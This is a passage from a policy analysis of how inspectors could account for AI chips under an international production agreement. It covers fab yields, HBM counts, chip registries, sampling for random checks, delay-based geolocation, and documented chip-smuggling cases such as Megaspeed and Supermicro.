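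Converting these chips into computing capacity adds more uncertainty. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese-made AI chips amount to 904,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Much of the range comes from doubt about how to compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. Relative to the estimate, the range is still narrower than ChinaTalk's range for foreign chips smuggled into China.

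### Dies and memory from abroad

A count of wafers made in China would have missed many of the dies behind Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025, because they came from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. They say Chinese buyers have used shell companies to get access to TSMC, and they believe the practice continues for other Huawei products.

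TSMC, the fab that a production agreement would rely on most, presumably knew how many dies it had made, but it did not know, or did not find out in time, who would end up with them. Inspectors counting wafers in Taiwan could have recorded every die and still attributed them to the wrong owner. Inspectors therefore have to check who the customer really is. They also have to count loose dies, because if they counted only finished chips, a state could store millions of dies and package them later.

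HBM followed a similar route. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between the announcement and the deadline, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China. States negotiating a chip agreement could stockpile in the same way, probably for much longer, so the opening stock would have to include dies and memory as well as finished chips.

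Sources differ on how Huawei has been getting HBM since then. Patel and colleagues expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. But in November 2026, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, even though Huawei was shipping processors with HBM that it described as its own. Huawei has not said who makes it.

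Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Huawei had raised the price of its coming Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months. The shortage is evidently real, but it has not stopped production. One source told Reuters that a smaller chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors in 2026. ChinaTalk had put Iluvatar's total shipments at only about 53,000 by mid-2025.

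### What a ten-point error in yield could hide

The yield problem becomes serious at the scale of the Chinese industry. As an illustration, suppose inspectors confirm that a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips, with about 80 large dies on each. In a year the fab prints

20,000 × 12 × 80 = 19.2 million dies

If the operator reports a yield of 40 percent when the true yield is 50 percent, inspectors expect 7.68 million working dies, but the fab makes 9.6 million. The operator can then hide 1.92 million working dies without hiding any wafers.

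The figure of 80 dies per wafer is itself an assumption. A common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If 3 millimeters at the edge are unusable, d is 294 millimeters, and 80 dies fit when each measures about 640 square millimeters. For dies of 800 square millimeters, closer in size to the one in an H100, the number is about 62. The fab would then print 14.9 million dies a year, and ten points of yield would hide 1.5 million. Inspectors can settle this part of the question by measuring a die.

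The same check is useful for published estimates. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies per month. At 80 dies per wafer, however, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones, so the claim is implausible for a month's output, though plausible for a year's.

If each processor needs two dies, roughly like the Ascend 910C, the 1.92 million hidden dies could make 960,000 processors. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is about 740,000 H100e, or about four-fifths of its estimate for all the AI chips China has ever made. An honest ten-point error in yield could therefore outweigh every other entry in the accounts.

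Hidden dies are of little use, though, until someone packages them with memory. The next table shows how many fewer processors the operator could hide if inspectors also counted HBM stacks. The figures are based on the assumptions that each processor uses eight stacks and that inspectors can count stacks to within 5 percent.

| What inspectors count | Remaining uncertainty | Processors it could hide |
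|---|---|---|
| Wafers only | Die yield of 40 or 50 percent | 960,000 |
| HBM, with enough for every reported die | 5 percent of 30.7 million stacks | 192,000 |
| Dies entering packaging and chips coming out | Packaging yield of 95 or 99 percent | 154,000 |
| HBM, with only 2 million stacks available | 5 percent of 2 million stacks | 12,500 |

When HBM is scarce, counting it is by far the most useful check. Two million stacks are enough for only 250,000 processors, however many dies the fab has made. But the count works only if inspectors know about nearly all the memory. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 would supply 875,000 processors, almost enough to use up all the hidden dies. A packaging count likewise fails if the state has a packaging line that inspectors don't know about. Chinese packaging yields may also be lower and less predictable than TSMC's.

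A state could also try to do without HBM. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory, such as the kind used in graphics cards and phones, unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods or for running them at scale. But if a state accepted the loss of speed, an inspector who recognizes AI chips only by their HBM would miss its chips.

Inspectors could largely avoid the yield problem by counting the rejects, since the working and rejected dies on a wafer must add up to the number printed. If inspectors take custody of all rejected dies and watch the operator destroy them, the operator gains nothing by calling a good die bad. This would be intrusive, because chipmakers treat their yields as trade secrets. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody swaps real rejects for working dies, and they would have to watch defective finished chips. Patel and colleagues describe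 a scheme in which two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with chips that didn't work but carried HBM that did.

### When a state refuses inspection

These cross-checks assume that inspectors can enter the plants. A state's refusal to let them in is obvious immediately, unlike an operator's falsified yield, and under Article VI the fab would then have to stop making AI chips. But a treaty body cannot shut down a fab in a country that refuses to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback of halting production likewise works only where the government is willing to enforce it, or where others can cut off the fab's supplies.

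Other states would then have to estimate the fab's output from outside, with errors perhaps as large as the fourfold difference between estimates of Ascend production in 2025. But as long as the state depends on foreign HBM, inspectors in South Korea and the United States can count the stacks it receives. Nobody had inspected a Chinese fab when Patel and colleagues counted 13 million imported stacks, with which Huawei could build at most about 1.6 million 910Cs.

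This limit will disappear if China learns to make HBM in large quantities. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to be able to make about 300,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month by the end of 2025. They think that, with the right equipment, China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year using less than half of its memory capacity. Memory makers in South Korea and the United States do the stacking themselves, but in China other companies are preparing to do it, so inspectors would have to count at several firms.

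Attempts to limit chip production by cutting off equipment have had gaps. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies ordering years' worth of tools whenever new US controls were coming, because matching Japanese and Dutch rules often came six months later or not at all. Production also does not depend entirely on EUV machines, since an older ASML model that China can buy is good enough for 7-nanometer chips. A production agreement that tracked only EUV machines would therefore miss the equipment that China already uses to make AI chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses a broader definition that covers machines for fabricating, testing, assembling and packaging AI chips.

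### Secret fabs

A secret fab would be worse for the accounts than a state's refusal, because other states would not know the accounts were incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody can secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today because the plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. They assert this without modeling it, but there is good reason to think they are right. In written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Isaacs (2025) says the industry uses hundreds of inputs, many of which require advanced technology to make. A secret fab would need a steady supply of these inputs, and all of its suppliers would have to keep the secret.

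Huawei's expansion is some evidence for their view. According to Patel and colleagues, the company bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It has worked through a network of related companies, yet analysts could follow the spending and identify fabs they believe Huawei owns. They were less certain about who controlled each fab and how much it would produce. So outsiders may be able to find a large fab without learning what it makes.

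A secret fab could become more practical if a country developed its own equipment industry, which would leave fewer foreign sales to track. Huawei has already set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. A secret fab could also become more practical if a violation required less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a project that needs 24,300 chips today would need 100. A smaller fab could make that many, or an older fab could make enough slower chips.

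Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a falling threshold would eventually make secret fabs feasible. But they argue that a fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data center it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centers before they lost the ability to find secret fabs. By then, secret fabs would not be their most pressing problem. They recommend tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips to delay secret fabs becoming feasible.

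A state that already has a large declared fab has little reason to build a secret one. Making 10,000 processors over a year, with two dies each, a yield of 40 percent and 80 dies per wafer, takes 625 wafers, or about 52 a month. A secret fab would need at least one of nearly every machine in the production process to make even that many. At SMIC, 52 wafers a month would be about 0.1 percent of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025, and an operator could try to pass them off as test wafers or phone processors.

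## Following each chip from the fab to its destruction

Inspectors can learn how many AI chips exist by counting them at the factory, but they need a record of each chip to find out whether it is still in a declared data center a year later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed such a record as part of a system for checking which AI models companies and governments train.

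In Shavit's system, every AI chip would save a trace of whatever model is in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the traces with the records. Inspectors would have to sample from all of a developer's chips, because a developer could train a prohibited model on chips it bought secretly, and inspectors would never see those traces. Shavit therefore added a "chip owner directory", a list of every chip's unique number and current owner, which all the governments involved would have to trust.

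Baker worked out in an appendix how inspectors could verify such a list, mostly with methods they already use in nuclear arms control. Baker wrote the appendix to show that verification is possible and does not recommend it as a policy. Baker and colleagues later proposed chain-of-custody checks as one way to rule out hidden clusters. They don't think a registry of individual chips is strictly necessary, but they expect it to make verification easier.

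### From the test line to the rack

The record begins before the chip is finished. The plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the fabs, so Shavit wants secure transport between them and a record of who holds the wafers and dies at each stage. If any go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its owner, its number goes into the directory under the owner's name.

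Baker's version would require more of states. They would report the location, specifications and identifier of every advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make the chips. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in a factory, data center, storage site or destruction site, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its use.

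The table combines the two proposals. Neither specifies every entry, so some of the details are inferences, as is the last column.

| Step | What the registry records | Who checks it | What a false entry would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test at the factory | Identifier and specifications | Inspectors compare the identifiers with the number of working chips | Two chips with the same identifier, or a chip that bypasses the count |
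| Entry in the registry | First owner and location | Registry staff compare the entry with the factory's list | Help from the manufacturer or from registry staff |
| Sale and shipment | Seller, buyer and destination | Registry staff compare both parties' reports; cameras and GPS devices follow the shipment | A seller and buyer who both lie, or a front company as the buyer |
| Installation | Data center | Inspectors visit the site | A convincing replica, or luck that inspectors never ask for the chip |
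| Inspection | Date and result | Inspectors read the identifier and look for tampering | A corrupt inspector, or a substitute chip with a copied identifier |
| Resale | New owner and location | Registry staff ask both parties; inspectors later ask the new owner for the chip | A buyer who keeps quiet, and luck that inspectors never ask for the chip |
| Destruction | Date and place | Inspectors or cameras watch | A fake or broken chip in place of a working one |

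Tracking depends on identifying each chip at every step. Shavit says chips often already carry a permanent serial number that inspectors can read both on the chip and electronically. A label alone would be too easy to copy. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

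Duplicate identifiers would be especially useful to a government that controls a chipmaker. If the factory gives two chips the same number, the owner can keep one in a declared data center and the other at a secret site. Inspectors who ask for that number will always find a chip at the declared data center. They can catch the duplication at the factory, where there would be one more working chip than numbers, but probably not later unless they find both chips.

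During an inspection, the inspector names a serial number and the operator has to produce that chip. A match shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold it. Operators who don't want inspectors inside could instead send the chip to a neutral site, after removing storage devices that hold sensitive data. An operator could claim to have shipped a missing chip the day before, so Baker suggests requiring operators to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

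### How many chips to check

Suppose the registry lists N chips, and d of them are not where it says they are. An inspector who picks one record at random has a d/N chance of choosing a missing chip. The chance that n independent checks all miss is (1 − d/N)^n, so the chance of catching at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

With 20 million records and 10,000 missing chips, one record in 2,000 is false. If inspectors make 6,000 checks,

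P = 1 − (1 − 10,000/20,000,000)^6,000 = 1 − 0.9995^6,000 ≈ 0.95

The IAEA's sampling formula, which assumes inspectors don't check the same item twice, gives almost the same result. A 95 percent chance of detection requires roughly 3N/d checks, so halving the number of missing chips doubles the number of checks. The next table uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

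| Missing chips among 20 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of detection | Inspectors needed for one round a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 600 | 1 |
| 10,000 | About 6,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | About 60,000 | 60 |
| 100 | About 600,000 | 600 |

For comparison, Shavit reports that the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, and Baker roughly estimates that they examine 140,000 items a year in physical inventories. Finding 10,000 missing chips would therefore take relatively few inspectors. Even monthly rounds, which would make it harder to borrow chips between inspections, would take only about 72.

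Shavit's own estimate is much higher because it covers the search for chips that took part in a prohibited training run, and a run can use very few. A run of 10^25 FLOP, spread over a year, needs only about 105 chips if each is three times as fast as an H100. In a world with 10 million such chips, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that run within 30 days of its end. This would take 232 inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit ten times lower, which by Shavit's formula would take about ten times as many checks.

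The choice of sites matters as much as the number of checks. Suppose the 20 million chips are in 200 data centers of 100,000 each, and all 10,000 missing chips belong to one of them. Inspectors could save on travel by checking 300 chips at each of 20 randomly chosen data centers. That is still 6,000 checks, but they have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the one with missing chips. If they check 30 chips at each of the 200 data centers instead, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent.

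A government could also take a few chips from each of many companies, so that no single company is missing many. To detect this, Shavit proposes sampling chips from all owners together, as if they were one owner.

The formula also treats any missing chip as a violation, even if the cause is an honest mistake. Suppose one record in 1,000 is wrong for an innocent reason, such as a typing error or an unreported repair. In 6,000 checks, inspectors would find about six missing chips if nobody had diverted any, and about nine if someone had taken 10,000. But they would find nine or more about 15 percent of the time even if nobody had diverted any. Inspectors would have to pursue each case until the owner produced the chip or explained what had happened to it, which is feasible for nine chips but requires owners to cooperate.

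### Chips that inspectors cannot draw

Like a count of all the chips, random checks can test whether the registry's entries are correct but not whether any chips are missing from it. Inspectors draw only from the listed chips, and d counts only those chips. If every entry is accurate but a state has another 200,000 unlisted chips, d is zero, so P is zero however many checks inspectors make.

Baker would partly fill this gap by also checking chips found in data centers against the registry. Inspectors would count the chips in a server room, read the identifiers of some of them and look those up. A chip with no entry would be a violation. Inspectors would also search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips during the visit. These checks can reveal unlisted chips at a declared data center,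 but inspectors have to know about the building first.

Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a state that tries to use many AI chips at undeclared sites, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. Part of this argument assumes that a chip at an undeclared site was either made secretly or moved there from a declared site. Inspectors could catch either by watching the factories for secret production and the declared sites for removals. The assumption fails for chips that an owner had before the registry began and never declared.

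For those chips, inspectors have to search using the other methods in Baker's appendix: satellite images, monitoring of purchases of data-center equipment, informants, and inspections of suspicious places. So although Baker's system is a strong version of chip accounting, its reliability depends partly on search.

Exemptions could leave further gaps. Shavit would exempt the small fraction of AI chips that individuals buy, and Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt too. If exemptions covered 1 percent of 20 million chips, 200,000 chips would go unchecked. This might not matter while thousands of separate owners held them, but a state could buy them up through intermediaries.

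### Locating a chip by signal delay

Physical inspections show where a chip is only on the day of the visit. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a cheaper check that inspectors could repeat almost continuously. A trusted computer at a known location (a landmark server) sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the answer took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

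distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where t is the time between question and answer, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. An answer within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers away.

A chip's owner can delay its answer to a server but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If they answer a server there within 2 milliseconds, they can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away, because an answer from Guangzhou would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chips may be in Guangzhou or in Singapore on a slow connection. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely follow a straight line, so the maximum distance calculated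 from the delay at the speed of light is usually much greater than the true distance.

Estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a server can be precise enough for export controls, which aim to keep chips out of certain countries. An agreement between the United States and China would need more precision, because each would worry about secret data centers on the other's territory. If a state moved chips to an undeclared building 50 kilometers from the declared one, their answers would take only about half a millisecond longer in fiber, and ordinary network delays could hide the difference. Inspectors would probably need a trusted server in or next to every declared data center.

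The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts the key and puts it in an ordinary computer near the landmark server, that computer can respond in the chip's place while the chip runs elsewhere. Shavit warns of attacks that recover keys from indirect signs of a chip's activity, such as its power use. Inspectors may be able to detect tampering later, since most physical attacks damage the chip, but an attack that only measures these signs might leave no mark.

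Baker and colleagues are skeptical that current AI chips could withstand a determined government. They cite a graduate student who broke the security module in Intel processors with a laptop, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in the security features of Intel and AMD chips in 2024. Companies can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits usually stay for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

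A chip also has to be switched on and connected to respond. Avellar notes that the method gives little visibility during shipping and storage. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a crate, broken, or running at a secret site with no outside connection. Avellar suggests using delay checks as a first alarm and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. A video call is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage it or fake it with AI. None of these checks helps with unregistered chips, since nobody knows to contact them.

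### Failed and scrapped chips

Chips fail, and owners replace working ones with faster models, so reports of scrapped chips are routine. Once inspectors accept a false report, they will never again select that chip for a random check.

How large this gap could become depends on how many chips owners report as scrapped and how many of those reports are false. This table applies assumed scrapping rates to a constant stock of 20 million chips.

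| Share of chips scrapped each year | Chips reported scrapped each year | Hidden each year if one report in ten is false | Hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 200,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 percent | 600,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 percent | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Even at the lowest rate, unverified scrapping would hide twice as many chips in a year as the 10,000 that inspectors could detect with 6,000 checks. A high scrapping rate would not prove cheating, because failure rates could reasonably vary with a chip's age, cooling and use.

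Shavit suggests an investigation when an owner reports many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. This would deter an owner from inventing a warehouse fire, but probably not from exaggerating routine failures by a few chips a week. Baker would have inspectors watch the destruction and leave cameras at the site.

Checking scrapped chips should be much easier than checking the whole registry, provided owners keep the scrapped chips until inspectors arrive. If owners report scrapping 600,000 chips in a year and 10,000 of those reports are false, inspectors would need about 180 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false report. They would need about 6,000 checks for the same chance of finding one of those 10,000 missing chips by sampling a registry of 20 million.

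Inspectors still have to identify each chip. A dead chip may be unable to sign a message or report its serial number electronically, so they may have only its physical markings. An owner could transfer the markings of a working chip to a broken one, hand over the broken chip, and keep the working one. Recording each chip's physical details at the factory would make this harder. Inspectors would also have to make sure the memory is destroyed, since a chip's HBM can still be usable after its processor fails.

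Baker's alternative is to require owners to store retired chips until they are too old to be useful, and then destroy them. A theft on the way to destruction would then matter less. But inspectors would have to guard growing stores of chips, some of them still working, for years, and for longer if an agreement slowed the development of new chips.

### Law and practice in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to prevent smuggling of AI chips to China, would be the closest US law to this system. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress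 has passed every year for half a century.

The requirement may be weaker than it sounds. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, accepted some existing security practices, and let the Commerce Department waive some rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text lists location checks and on-site audits as alternatives, so the department could require only one. The department would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement.

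Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because an operator who knows the date of an audit can bring diverted chips back in time. Baker asks for audits that are both random and at short notice in the appendix. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little.

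The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

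By then Nvidia was already offering software that does part of this tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence program, widely available since May 2026, collects data on the health, identity and location of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes how location is estimated from network delay and other data that the chips report. Exame, citing earlier Reuters reporting, says that delay to Nvidia's servers can indicate which country a chip is in, which is about what one would expect from the physics.

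Nvidia first made the program a condition for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. That would be 0.5 percent of a registry of 20 million.

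Customers install the software on their own servers, so it is less reliable if they are dishonest. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it collects data without this confirmation, so a customer could presumably falsify the data more easily. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will take effect, how it will verify locations during audits, or what penalties customers will face.

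Even a complete version of these measures would give the US government records only of chips that go abroad. A registry under an agreement between the United States and China would also have to include chips that stay in the United States and chips that Chinese companies make. China would also have little reason to trust records that an American company keeps on its own servers. Shavit's directory would need an international body to run it, or at least records that each side could check independently.

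Nvidia also plans to inspect some chips in person after delivery, but government inspectors are scarce. Avellar writes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had a small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. The administration has requested a 2027 budget of $450 million for the bureau, but Avellar does not expect that to be enough. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but the United States had no system for accrediting them.

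## What chip smuggling shows about losses after sale

The best available evidence on how AI chips go missing after a sale comes from US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and some buyers there have paid one and a half to two times the normal price to get them anyway. The controls were not designed to account for every chip, but manufacturers, governments and journalists have tried to find out where the chips went. Their investigations show which records revealed a diversion and how long it took anyone to notice. Courts have so far tested few of the allegations.

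### Two estimates of the same quantity

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from diversion cases and once from the market inside China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

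A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each step matters. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro chips went to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints reduces 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports is 80 percent, and its median for the share of smuggling that anyone detects is 25 percent, which gives

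191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. In the simplified calculation, a detection rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million H100e and 80 percent gives 190,000.

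Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates it at between 10 and 80 percent in its main text, and between 10 and 60 percent in a note. It bases the median of its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also learn about earlier shipments.

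For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up because it assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

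An average of the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate, gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

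The lower end of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the range, because an error in one estimate can offset an error in the other. But errors offset each other only to the extent that the estimates are independent. Some of the same chips and news reports probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

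Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced one for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
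| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing capacity because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Their agreement only modestly supports the total because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS method and several of its inputs.

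US officials estimated in July 2025 that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. People familiar with the US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is almost seven times the officials' figure, and the bottom of its range for that year is more than twice that figure. If Epoch AI is roughly right, the US government was unaware of most of the losses.

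### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is a Singapore company, founded in 2023, that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. In December 2025 Bloomberg published two counts of its hardware, which Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If Megaspeed had not scrapped or legally resold any,

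discrepancy = 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

or about 37 percent of what it had imported. The import figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that a trade-data company had compiled, according to Crypto News Navigator, a website that relayed Bloomberg's report.

The same account suggests that a count by model would have shown a larger shortfall. More than half of the imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would be at least 68,000 chips, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells on their visits. The shortfall in Blackwells alone would then be larger than the total shortfall, which is possible if the customs count missed some older chips, or if Nvidia's visits and its catalogue date from different times.

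Neither count establishes that the missing processors went to China. They could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited, which is why Epoch AI's model allows for anything between zero and 50,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, according to the Associated Press. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that he had no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country.

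Later reporting describes larger sums but does not establish where the hardware is. According to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, Reuters examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals and found $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, but no evidence that any of it was delivered to China. The news site The Information alleged that a network including Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

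Long before Bloomberg published the discrepancy, the US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing unusual activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list. Yet Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's imports runs to November 2025, with a batch of Blackwells arriving shortly before then.

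Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, about two years after opening the inquiry and almost a year after the discrepancy became public. Senator Pete Ricketts complained about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Less than two weeks before the blacklisting, Megaspeed had announced that a US law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The company did not disclose how many it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

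### Supermicro and Hao Global

In the largest indictment, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers the front company ordered ended up in China, but the only deliveries there that they specify were worth $510 million and took place in April and May 2025.

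Prosecutors say the buyer in this case had no capacity to store or use as many servers as it ordered. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the hold and the indictment, but does not give its length. The charges were still unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate.

In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The scheme had started a year earlier. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from the scheme as having reached China, about 1 percent of all the chips on its list of allegations.

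Lenovo, the seller, had recorded a sale to a customer who had falsified his identity. It told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale." Lenovo's own sales records could have balanced, but investigators found more than $50 million in payments from China behind the purchases, which did not fit an ordinary domestic customer.

### Customs records in China and Malaysia

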